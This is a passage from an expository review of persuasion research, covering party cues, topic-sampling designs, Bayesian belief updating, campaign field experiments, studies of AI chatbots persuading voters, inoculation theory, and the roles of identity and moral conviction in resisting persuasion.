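Tappin and Mckay (2026) tested two possible reasons why party cues matter more in some contexts than in others. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, they report that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not by itself. Some of the variation between issues may therefore come from how much people know about the policy.

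Tappin's result rules out the broadest version of the sceptic's claim, that the choice of topic hardly matters for any kind of influence. All 34 of his issues were policy issues, so topics can differ a great deal even within one domain. But this doesn't show that the effects of arguments vary as much as those of cues. A cue works through people's loyalty to a party, so it adds little when the parties' positions are already well known, whereas an argument can still contain something new.

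### AI persuasion in politics and health

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares AI persuasion across domains. It combines 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Six estimates are about politics, four about health and two about other subjects. Each estimate is the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, in standard deviations.

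The AI's performance relative to humans was 0.04 standard deviations lower in politics than in health, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). This is very weak evidence that the two domains are equally resistant, because the confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.12. The typical op-ed in Coppock's research has an effect of about 0.1, so the data are compatible with a difference between domains as large as an ordinary persuasive effect, or even twice as large.

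The result is also fragile. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the AI model and for whether people had a conversation or read a single message, the gap grew to 0.22 and became significant (p = 0.008). They warn that this may be overfitting, because the adjusted model estimates six numbers from only 12 data points. It is also hard to separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the format, because all four health estimates used single messages, while four of the six political ones used conversations. And two of the health estimates measured how effective people found vaccination messages, not whether the messages changed their minds.

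More studies of the same kind would add data but would still compare AI persuaders with human ones. As with the ten policy issues in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the difference between the two doesn't measure how much people resist each subject. To measure that, researchers would need to compare each persuader with a control group that receives no persuasion.

### Treating topics as a random sample

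Most of these difficulties come from having too few topics. In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) observe that researchers often test a general theory about policy attitudes on one topic, such as the environment, even though another topic might have given a different answer. They propose defining the whole population of topics of interest, drawing a random sample from it and running the same experiment on each sampled topic. Clifford and Rainey describe statistical methods for analysing the results in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*.

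The reason for doing this is clear from the standard error of the average effect in a domain. In a simple version, with people divided evenly among topics, it is:

standard error = √(between-topic variance ÷ number of topics + person-level variance ÷ number of people)

Recruiting more people shrinks only the second part. The first part shrinks only if the researchers add topics.

Suppose, for illustration, that the true effects in a domain vary from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 4 points, or a variance of 16. If a study covers three topics, this variation alone leaves a standard error of √(16 ÷ 3), or 2.3 points, in the estimate of the domain's average effect, even if a million people take part. Covering fifty topics reduces that error to √(16 ÷ 50), or 0.6 points.

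The second part is the person-level variance. If people's answers also vary by 15 points around what their first answer would predict, and half of the participants receive no persuasion, this variance is 4 × 15², or 900, because the effect is a difference between two groups, each with half the participants.

| Topics | People | Error from topics | Error from people | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
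| 3 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A study with fifty topics and 1,000 people is more than twice as precise as one with three topics and 10,000 people. The first study has only 20 people per topic, far too few to learn anything about any one of them, but the errors largely cancel out when averaged across topics.

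Comparing two domains is harder still, because both averages contain error. With three topics in each domain, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2.3² + 2.3²), or about 3.3 points, however many people take part. One domain could look six points more resistant than the other just because of which topics the researchers picked. With fifty topics in each, a gap of two points would be unlikely to arise from the choice of topics alone.

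In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the AI's gain over the cards for strengthened beliefs under explicit steering was 8 points larger in policy than in health. If we count three health concerns and nine policy proposals across the three countries, a between-topic standard deviation of about 6 points would make that gap unremarkable. Three topics are too few to tell whether the real standard deviation is 6 points or 1.

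#### How large is the spread?

The 4 points in the illustration are a guess, and the argument for using many topics depends on that number. If every topic in a domain had nearly the same true effect, studying one would be enough. *The limits and strengths of single-topic experiments* stresses that how far a result generalises depends on how similar the topics are, and notes that single-topic studies keep some important advantages.

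Research on messages gives a rough idea of how much topics differ. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, a paper on how much testing health campaigns should do, considers standard deviations between messages of 0.1 to 0.8 times the average effect, a range that includes the campaign archive's figure of about half. If topics vary as much as messages do, and an AI conversation moves opinion by 8 points on average, the standard deviation between topics would be between 0.8 and 6.4 points. An average over three topics would then have a standard error of about half a point at the low end and 3.7 points at the high end. Topics could also vary more than messages, as Tappin's work on party cues might suggest.

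The formula also assumes a random sample of topics, which researchers rarely draw. They tend to pick topics that are in the news, divide people or have produced large effects before, as with the 60 British policy questions in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Adding more topics of the same kind makes the average more precise but no more representative. It is also unclear what a random sample of health beliefs would be, since nobody has a complete list. A list of medical treatments would give a different population from a list of common health myths.

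Experiments can cover many topics more easily with AI, because one instruction can make a chatbot argue about any topic, while writing fifty sets of cards takes a long time. The AI experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 political issues. No comparable set of issues exists for health or finance, so the sceptic could still be right about how much those domains differ from politics.

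## Does prior knowledge make beliefs harder to change?

Tappin and McKay's work on party cues suggests that people are harder to influence on some topics because they already know a lot about them. If so, the voter in the ballot example would be open to argument about drainage because she knows almost nothing that she could weigh against her neighbour's flood records.

Evidence from elections fits this explanation well, but experiments in which researchers supplied the knowledge themselves fit it less well. These experiments suggest that a belief with plenty of support can still be easy to change if the person who holds it has never heard an argument against it.

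### A belief as an average of evidence

Bayesian statistics, a theory of how to revise beliefs given evidence, turns the idea into a formula. Suppose the voter rates the drainage measure from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent). Each thing she learns about it, such as a flooded cellar or a councillor's remark, suggests a rating, with some error. If all these observations are equally reliable, her best estimate is the average of the ratings they suggest.

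Say that she has made n₀ observations, which average m₀. This is her prior. A message then gives her n more observations, which average m. The new average is the sum of all the observations divided by their number:

new belief = (n₀ × m₀ + n × m) ÷ (n₀ + n)

Bayes' rule gives exactly this answer if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If some observations are more reliable than others, each is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. One careful engineering survey may count as much as ten rumours.

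Suppose her prior is 30 and the message points to 80 and is worth two observations. If she had only two observations to begin with, her new belief is (2 × 30 + 2 × 80) ÷ 4, or 55. If she had twenty, it is (20 × 30 + 2 × 80) ÷ 22, or 34.5. Subtracting the old belief from the new one shows where the difference comes from:

change in belief = n ÷ (n₀ + n) × (m − m₀)

In the first case she moves halfway to 80, and in the second only one eleventh of the way. A survey before the message would have recorded 30 in both cases.

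Persuasion also gets harder as it goes on. The first message raises her belief by 25 points, to 55. A second message with two new observations at 80 raises it by only 8.3 points, to 63.3. A message that only repeats the first should have no effect, because it adds no observations.

The value of n depends on both the message and the listener. It is very small for a vague claim, and also for a detailed claim from someone the listener thinks is lying. So when a message fails to persuade her, the reason may be that she already knew a lot or that the message gave her no useful evidence.

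### Why campaigns rarely change votes for president

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines the results of 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine new experiments by Kalla and Broockman. In such an experiment, a campaign contacts randomly selected voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and the researchers compare their votes with those of voters the campaign did not contact.

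The best estimate of the effect of contact on votes in a general election was zero. Across the earlier experiments, contact in the two months before the election changed votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The largest effect consistent with the data was one voter in 175.

The same methods worked better in other circumstances. In ballot measure campaigns, the average effect was about 3.2 points. Contact long before a general election also seemed to move votes by about two points when researchers asked voters immediately afterward, but the effect disappeared in the two experiments that followed voters for longer.

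Kalla and Broockman give two main reasons why late campaign contact fails to persuade voters. First, by election day voters have usually come across all the arguments in the media and kept the ones they care about. They may not know everything, but a voter who has ignored a fact on the news for weeks is unlikely to take it in from a leaflet. Second, the party label gives most voters an easy way to choose and seldom conflicts with their other opinions.

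Voters have usually heard less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, and the ballot shows no party to follow. So we can't tell from the field experiments whether a vote on a drainage measure is easier to change than a vote for president because the voter knows less or because her party loyalty isn't involved.

### Party loyalty or prior information?

Broockman and Kalla tried to separate two explanations for resistance to persuasion during the 2020 presidential election, as Kalla told Matt Grossmann in the podcast episode *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (2022). They call the first "partisan intoxication", meaning that voters resist whatever goes against their party. The second is that voters treat a campaign message as information, which affects them less the more they already know.

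The election suited the test because both candidates had a party label, but voters knew much more about one of them. Donald Trump had been in the news every day for four years as president, while Joe Biden was still fairly unfamiliar to many voters even though he had been vice-president for eight years. Broockman and Kalla ran survey experiments with nearly 100,000 people. Each person read a message for or against one candidate, or read no message, and then said how they would vote.

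Messages about Biden, both positive and negative, moved the margin between the candidates by about 4 points, compared with about 1.5 points for messages about Trump. If loyalty were the main obstacle to persuasion, messages about either man should have had little effect.

The formula gives a rough idea of how large this difference in knowledge would have to be. The messages about Biden had 2.7 times as large an effect. If both sets of messages contained equally good evidence and were equally far from what voters already thought, voters' opinions of Trump must have had at least 2.7 times as much evidence behind them. This is only an illustration, since the formula describes gradual change, while a vote changes all at once when an opinion crosses some threshold.

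The informational account also fits the evidence on who moved and which messages moved them. Praise of Biden moved Republicans as well as wavering Democrats, and strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones. Specific messages worked better than vague ones. For example, the most persuasive message in Biden's favour described how he had acted against the Ebola virus as vice-president, which gives a voter more information than a general charge that Trump is bad for democracy.

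After reading a critical message about Trump, voters rated him lower on the subject it covered, so they didn't simply refuse to believe it, but their overall opinion of him hardly changed. A voter with twenty beliefs about the president would respond the same way, because making one of them less favorable has little effect on the overall opinion.

This is probably the best evidence that prior information matters, because both sides of the comparison included party labels. But Broockman and Kalla could not randomly assign how much voters knew, and Trump differs from Biden in other ways. Many Americans see supporting or opposing Trump as part of their identity, which a measure of how strongly they identify as Republicans may miss. Kalla also told Grossmann that the result needs to be repeated with other candidates, and that the exact effect sizes mean little because people answered right after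 reading the message.

Loyalty and knowledge are also hard to separate in principle. Kalla pointed out that a party label is itself valuable information, since a voter who knows that a candidate is a Democrat knows a lot about that candidate's positions. Some apparent loyalty may therefore be knowledge that a voter has built up over the years.

### AI conversations about candidates and psychedelics

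Experiments with AI systems show a similar pattern on a wider range of votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI system that argued for one of two leading candidates. They also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelics. Participants in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

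The table shows how far apart participants ended up after talking to AI systems on opposite sides. In the United States, for example, participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). After adjusting for their first answers, the two groups differed by 2.9 points.

| Vote | The AI argued for | Gap (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | Harris or Trump | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
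| Canadian federal election, 2025 | Carney or Poilievre | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president, 2025 | Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, people without extreme views | Yes or no | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

These are gaps between two groups that the AI pushed in opposite directions, so if both sides argued equally well, each group moved about half as much on average. Some people moved further. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the AI was better at persuading people who initially opposed its candidate than at strengthening existing support.

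The order is what one would expect if prior knowledge makes beliefs harder to change. In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee notes that presidential nominees are among the best-known people in politics, and that many assume opinions of Trump are nearly impossible to change. Far fewer people in Massachusetts are likely to have spent years thinking about how the state should regulate psychedelics.

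Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence also made it much less persuasive. The gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This supports the Bayesian prediction that a message with less evidence moves people less. It doesn't test whether prior knowledge makes beliefs harder to change, because the instructions changed what the AI told people, not what they already knew.

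#### What else differed between the votes

Lin and colleagues did not vary how much people knew, and the votes differ in other ways that could explain the same order. Parties nominated the presidential candidates, while the psychedelics measure appeared on the ballot without a party label. Canadians and Poles may have been less attached to their parties than Americans, or the AI may have had better arguments in those countries. The Massachusetts figure also leaves out people with extreme views, while the US presidential figure includes many people who began near one end of the scale.

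The data can't easily settle the matter either. Lin and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted how far people's views moved in Canada and Poland. In Canada they considered 19, including interest in politics and warmth towards each party, but not how much participants knew about the candidates. Trust in AI was the best predictor in Canada and age was the best in Poland, where older people's views moved less.

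Participants with extreme views on psychedelics make a useful comparison because they all faced the same question. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved only 5.6 points away from it. So an extreme opinion can still change easily, as it would if someone had chosen a firm "no" without much evidence. But general public ignorance about psychedelics can't explain why opponents moved further than supporters. Supporters may have read more about the subject, or the AI may have had a better case for legalisation. With only 99 strong opponents, the difference could also be chance.

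The conversations about psychedelics changed some related opinions too. Among people without extreme views, talking to the AI that argued for a yes vote, rather than the one that argued for a no vote, made them 8.9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general. On cannabis, the difference was only 2.6 points and not statistically significant. Massachusetts had allowed recreational cannabis for years, so residents had plenty of experience to judge it by. However, the AI was arguing about psychedelics, and much of what it said may not have applied to cannabis.

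### Biased AI on obscure topics

If knowledge protects people, they should be especially easy to persuade about things they have barely heard of. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose such topics, including the Lacey Act of 1900 and covenant marriage, for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no deliberate bias. The researchers did not tell them about the bias until the end.

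Most participants used the AI like a search engine. About 81% of opening questions were of the form "What is covenant marriage?", and the answers affected participants' opinions. On topics that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who talked to the conservative AI had 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in favour than those who talked to the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually favour, the conservative AI reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans, with odds ratios of about 4.

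Even the neutral AI moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the liberal topics. Fisher and colleagues suggest that partisans are inconsistent on little-known issues because no politician has told them which side their party takes. A plain description can then be enough to create an opinion.

These results show that an AI system can easily influence opinions on unfamiliar topics. The opinion task included no familiar topics, so the results don't show whether the system would have less influence on those. Fisher and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the participants who had known nothing about their topic, and report that the results did not change. If a little knowledge gave much protection, these participants should have changed their opinions noticeably more than the full group. However, everyone in the study knew little, so the differences in knowledge may have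 been too small to matter.

A second task used more familiar topics. Participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, then revised their budget after talking to the AI. Republicans who talked to the liberal AI raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Democrats who talked to the conservative AI cut education by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

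Everyone knows something about schools and the police, so familiarity with a subject doesn't make people immune to persuasion. But none of the participants had ever run this imaginary city. Like the investors in Akbulut and colleagues' study, who had just learned about two invented funds, they may have had firm general views but only weak opinions about the particular choice they faced.

Knowing about the persuader, as well as the topic, may help people resist persuasion. Among Democrats who discussed conservative topics with a biased AI, those who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the bias. The evidence is thin, because participants rated their own knowledge and the pattern was weak or absent elsewhere. About 54% of those who talked to a biased AI recognised the bias, but this made no detectable difference to how much it influenced them.

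### Well-informed people also hear more

Knowledge has an effect in the opposite direction as well, because people who follow a subject are more likely to come across new arguments about it and to understand them. William McGuire built this into a theory of persuasion in the 1960s, and the political scientist John Zaller applied it to public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In its simplest form, the theory breaks persuasion into two steps:

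chance of changing one's mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Politically aware people are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it, because they know enough to recognise and reject messages that conflict with their values.

Suppose that a person who ignores politics has a 10% chance of hearing an argument and an 80% chance of accepting it if they do. For a moderately attentive person, both chances are 50%. For somebody who reads about politics all day, they are 90% and 10%. Multiplying the two chances gives a probability of persuasion of 8% for the first person, 25% for the second and 9% for the third, so moderately attentive people change their minds most often.

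The theory makes it harder to compare experiments with ordinary life. An experimenter shows everyone the message, so the chance of receiving it is close to 100%. In the example, the three people would then change their minds 80%, 50% and 10% of the time, and the one who knows least would seem the easiest to persuade. Outside the laboratory, that person rarely hears the argument. A conversation with a chatbot is closer to the experiment, because someone who asks about the Lacey Act will receive an answer, though they may not understand it.

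However, voters' failure to receive messages doesn't explain why campaigns have so little effect in general elections. In Kalla and Broockman's own field experiments, canvassers spoke to voters face to face, so the voters must have heard some of the case, but nearly all of these experiments found no effect on votes. When a campaign does reach voters, it seems to fail because they don't accept its message.

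### Beliefs that nobody has questioned

The truisms that McGuire found so easy to attack were beliefs that almost everyone held. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested four of them on 168 students at the University of Illinois: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, that penicillin has greatly benefited mankind, that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year.

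The students thought they were trying out a test of analytic ability. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined the main point of each paragraph. Some passages attacked a truism with arguments and supposed facts. Others defended it, either by arguing for it or by describing and refuting arguments against it. Afterwards, the students rated their agreement with each truism on a 15-point scale.

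The table shows the students' average agreement when any defence came before the attack. An attack could use arguments that the students had already seen refuted, or new ones.

| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Arguments in favour | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted arguments against | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
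| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

One short passage lowered students' agreement from 12.44 to 9.94 on health advice they had probably heard since childhood. McGuire's explanation is that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. The beliefs are then like an animal raised in a germ-free environment, which seems healthy but gets sick when first exposed to a virus.

According to inoculation theory, refuting some weak counterarguments in advance should protect a belief, much as a vaccine protects against disease. In this experiment, students who had read refutations almost completely resisted the same arguments, averaging 12.16. Against new arguments they scored 9.96, about the same as students who had read nothing. They resisted new arguments better only when they had also read arguments in favour of the belief.

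#### Does inoculation fit the Bayesian account?

The Bayesian formula explains part of this. Once a student learns why an argument is wrong, that argument should no longer count as evidence, so its n falls to about zero, while n for other arguments stays the same.

The formula fits the results for arguments in favour of the belief less well. These arguments should have added to n₀ and made the belief more resistant to every attack. Before the attack, they raised agreement by about a point, more than any other defence. After the attack, however, agreement was only 0.6 points higher than with no defence, which was not a statistically significant difference. McGuire thought that the arguments seemed too obvious for students to bother using, and that students took them seriously only after a refutation had shown them that somebody might disagree.

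Giving students facts in favour of a belief did little to protect it. This casts doubt on the idea that knowledge makes beliefs harder to change, because McGuire decided at random which students received the extra information, while the election studies could only compare topics that people already knew more or less about.

These findings have some limits. The students read two supporting arguments in five minutes, which is very different from following four years of news about a president. Some of the averages come from as few as 24 students, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Truisms are also an unusual kind of belief, and McGuire chose them because almost everyone agreed with them.

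The main finding has held up in a much larger study, though. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. They used one of the old truisms, updated from penicillin to antibiotics, and a new one about the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Students who had read refutations resisted it better than those who had read supporting arguments or nothing.

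Fransen and colleagues also had to exclude almost one in five of the students who had properly completed the first session, an unexpectedly high proportion, because they didn't agree strongly enough with one or both truisms. A belief can evidently stop being a truism. Fransen and colleagues suggest that support for childhood vaccination was vulnerable in this way because parents had never had to think about why vaccines matter or learn how to answer the case against them.

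### Knowing a fact without using it

Hearing a false statement can also affect people who know it is false. Psychologists have long found that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, a pattern called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

The psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer, even when the statements contradicted facts that participants could state correctly on a separate test. Participants read a series of statements and later judged how true a mix of repeated and new statements seemed.

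The formula doesn't account for the effect of repetition. A repeated sentence contains no new observation, so n is zero and the belief should stay where it was. It moves because people often judge a statement by a quick impression instead of searching their memory for everything they know. Their knowledge protects them only if it comes to mind.

The effect on well-known facts is small. Someone may rate a familiar falsehood as slightly less false without coming to believe it. But the effect matters when comparing domains, because people might know equally much about two subjects yet use that knowledge less in one, for example when skimming health tips on a phone. Familiarity also complicates efforts to correct misinformation.

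### Knowledge, confidence and answers to objections

The formula treats n₀ as the amount of evidence behind a belief. But how far people move depends on how much weight they give that evidence, and people are poor judges of how much they know. A person who has read two articles and thinks the matter settled will behave as though n₀ were twenty. Confidence can therefore make a belief hard to change even when the person knows little, at least for a while, although it did little to protect the beliefs of McGuire's students once they had read an attack.

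Being able to answer objections to a belief is different from knowing a lot about the subject or being sure of the belief. A man who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for fifteen years may know a lot about it and be quite sure that it works. If a chatbot tells him that a new analysis has cast doubt on the tablet, he may not know how to reply, because nobody has ever argued with him about it. His sister, who argues about immigration at every family dinner, may know fewer facts about immigration than he knows about his tablet, but she has heard the main objections to her view many times and has a reply to each.

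She may not have needed the practice. In the original inoculation experiment, some students wrote refutations themselves and others only read them, and Fransen and colleagues report that the results were the same. Seeing an objection together with a good answer may be enough.

If hearing opposing arguments is what makes people harder to persuade, then how much they know about a domain is a poor guide to how well they will resist an AI system there. People often hear opposing arguments about politics because parties pay professionals to make them, but hardly anyone campaigns against brushing one's teeth. Long-standing health beliefs could therefore be easier to change than political ones, even if people know more about their health and feel surer of it.

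## Do identity and moral conviction make beliefs harder to change?

The sister who argues about immigration at every family dinner may have another reason to keep her view. Suppose most of her friends volunteer with her for a campaign group, and she thinks people on the other side are heartless. If she changed her mind, she could lose friends and think less of herself. Her brother is used to his blood pressure tablet, but nobody would think less of him for switching if his doctor recommended a different one.

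A person's identity stakes in a belief are what they might lose by changing it. Reasonable evidence suggests that identity and moral conviction reduce how far some beliefs move, although researchers have found it hard to separate their effects from those of knowledge. Much less evidence supports the claim that hearing good arguments against a cherished belief usually makes people believe it more strongly.

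### How identity could protect a belief

The best-known account of how this works is the legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, which starts from what a person gains and loses by changing a belief. In a 2012 article in *Nature*, Kahan gave the example of a barber in a small South Carolina town who asks his customers to sign a petition for action on climate change. The petition will hardly affect the climate, but the barber could easily lose his livelihood.

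Suppose the barber's opinion has a one in 100 million chance of deciding a climate policy worth $10,000 to him, and that disagreeing with his neighbours would lose him a tenth of his customers. Having the right opinion is then worth a hundredth of a cent to him, while losing the customers would cost him thousands of dollars a year, so he is better off agreeing with his neighbours even if they are wrong.

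Kahan argues that the risk of falling out with his neighbours influences the barber's reasoning without his noticing. When he comes across a report that contradicts their views, he feels uneasy and looks for reasons to dismiss it. He remembers a cold winter, wonders who paid for the research and checks the method for mistakes. If the report had agreed with his neighbours, he would have accepted it without checking. After years of this, he has collected a lot of evidence for one side but sincerely believes he has weighed both.

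On this account, a domain resists persuasion only to the extent that its topics have become tests of loyalty. Few people would lose a friend over their view of a drainage measure, but more might if a political party made the measure a cause.

### How a strong prior can look like a motive

People judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. In a classic 1979 experiment, described by Velez and Liu (2024) in *Confronting Core Issues*, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students two studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one finding that it did and the other that it didn't. Students thought the study supporting their own view was better designed and more convincing.

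Someone with no stake in the matter could do the same, even though it looks like bias. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Ben is 90% sure that it doesn't. Both are told about a study and, before learning its result, think it 70% likely to be sound. They then read that it found no deterrent effect. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time.

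By Ann's lights, a sound study had only an 18% chance of finding no effect (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while an unsound one had a 50% chance. Bayes' rule gives her new confidence that the study is sound:

0.7 × 0.18 ÷ (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 46%

The same calculation for Ben gives 79%. Ann and Ben read the same study and followed the same rule, but Ann now doubts the study and Ben trusts it more than before. Her lower opinion of it comes entirely from what she already believed.

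The study still lowers Ann's confidence in deterrence from 90% to 72%. She would become *more* confident only if she thought studies like this one were wrong more often than right. So if people regularly become more confident after seeing contrary evidence that they have no special reason to distrust, a strong prior is a poor explanation and a motive becomes more likely.

Another way to separate the effect of identity from that of prior knowledge is to change how much identity matters without giving people any evidence. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026), in *Us vs Them*, did this in an online experiment with a representative sample of 12,960 Americans. They drew attention to an economic or a cultural conflict but gave no news about it, and disagreement on a range of political issues rose by between 8% and 35%. Prior knowledge can't easily explain this increase.

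The experiment shows that identity can change the opinions people report, but it doesn't show that identity makes those opinions harder to change with an argument. Gennaioli and colleagues also found that beliefs shifted away from groups that were no longer prominent, and that some people switched between the conservative and progressive sides. How much a topic matters to people's identity may therefore depend on which conflict they have in mind at the time.

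### Political and non-political beliefs

The most direct comparison of political and non-political beliefs comes from a brain-imaging experiment. For *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016) recruited 40 people in and around Los Angeles who were strongly liberal and described themselves as political. Each participant saw eight political statements, such as "Abortion should be legal", and eight non-political ones, including claims that a daily multivitamin improves health and that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. Participants had already rated their agreement with every statement at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

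In the scanner, participants read five short challenges to each statement and then rated it again. To make the challenges compelling, Kaplan and colleagues exaggerated or distorted facts in many of them. For example, participants read that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, when it actually had fewer.

Belief in the non-political statements fell by 1.28 points on average and belief in the political ones by 0.31, about a quarter as much. About seven weeks later, ratings were still 0.75 points below their original level for the non-political statements and 0.20 points below for the political ones. People who changed more on one set also tended to change more on the other (a correlation of 0.52), so some of the resistance depended on the person rather than the belief.

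This is a large gap between beliefs that people had rated as equally strong. But Kaplan and colleagues point out that identity needn't be the cause. Their participants probably knew more about the political issues, had met challenges to their views before and had answers ready. They may also have been better at spotting distortions about politics. By the formula from the previous section, a gap of this size would appear without any motive if the political beliefs had at least four times as much evidence behind them as the others.

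Another difference between the statements is that most of the non-political ones were claims of fact. A single good fact can refute the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, but no single fact can show that abortion should be illegal. Participants also read challenges to every statement, so the experiment can't show how much their ratings would have dropped without the challenges. People who pick the top of a scale often pick a lower rating when asked again, and this may happen more with a belief about light bulbs than with one about abortion.

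The brain scans are inconclusive. Challenges to political beliefs produced more activity in the default mode network, brain regions associated with thinking about oneself, which fits the identity explanation. However, parts of this network also help retrieve memories, so participants could have been recalling counterarguments. People who resisted more had more activity in the amygdala and part of the insula, two regions linked to emotion, but the correlations were modest (about 0.35), and Kaplan and colleagues calculated them across all the challenges, not just the political ones.

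### Caring about values and caring about outcomes

A belief can matter to someone without being part of their identity. In a 1989 meta-analysis, the psychologists Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly argued that researchers had used the word "involvement" to mean different things. *Value-relevant* involvement means that the topic is connected to a person's important values. *Outcome-relevant* involvement means that it affects something the person wants, such as money or a degree. Johnson and Eagly also distinguished *impression-relevant* involvement, a concern with how one's opinion will look to others.

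People with high value-relevant involvement were harder to persuade than people with low involvement. By contrast, outcome-relevant involvement made people easier to persuade with strong arguments and, less consistently, harder to persuade with weak ones.

An experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) shows why outcomes might have this effect. Students heard a proposal to make everyone pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Those who thought the exam might start the next year, in time to affect them, were influenced mainly by the quality of the arguments. Those who thought it was ten years away paid more attention to whether the source was an expert. Having something at stake made students think harder about the arguments, which made good arguments more persuasive.

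Caring about the outcome could make people easier to persuade in domains such as health and personal finance. Someone deciding whether to refinance a home loan mainly wants the right answer, so she may be more open to an AI system that offers good reasons, or reasons that look good. A tester who expects strong resistance in these domains because they matter so much to people could therefore be wrong.

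The evidence on values is weaker than the evidence on outcomes. Experimenters can tell a randomly chosen group of students that an exam starts next year, but they can't randomly assign deep values, so they have usually compared people who already differed in how much they cared. Petty and Cacioppo objected in 1990 that such people also tend to differ in other ways, such as how much they know.

#### Moral conviction

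Since the mid-2000s, Linda Skitka and colleagues have found that moral conviction predicts things that other measures of attitude strength don't fully explain. For example, people with a strong moral conviction about an issue prefer more distance from those who disagree, even after researchers account for how extreme, important and certain the attitude is. In a 2012 experiment by Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, people whose opposition to torture was a moral conviction were less likely to give in to a group that supported it.

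These people might also have had better arguments against torture. Andrew Luttrell and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2016 paper, *Making it moral*, by leading some participants to believe that their view had a moral basis and others that it had a non-moral one. In two experiments, participants who thought their view was moral changed it less after reading a persuasive message. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, differences in knowledge can't explain the result. This is probably the cleanest evidence that moral conviction itself produces resistance, although a sense of conviction created minutes earlier is much weaker than a lifelong one.

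Moral conviction doesn't protect a belief equally against every message, though. In 2019, Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty gave people moral or practical arguments against a view they held. The more someone's view rested on moral concerns, the more persuasive the moral argument was compared with the practical one. Researchers who test only practical arguments could therefore overestimate how firmly people hold their moral beliefs.

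### The backfire effect

Identity might do more than slow persuasion, in that challenging a cherished belief could strengthen it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" in 2010. When they corrected the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, some conservatives came to believe it more. Many people concluded that arguing with committed partisans is counterproductive.

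Later researchers mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable backfire. Days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when emotions were high, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people information about gun safety and also found no backfire. Velez and Liu also note that Nyhan and Reifler's second study found backfire only among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important issue, a subgroup Nyhan and Reifler identified after seeing the data.

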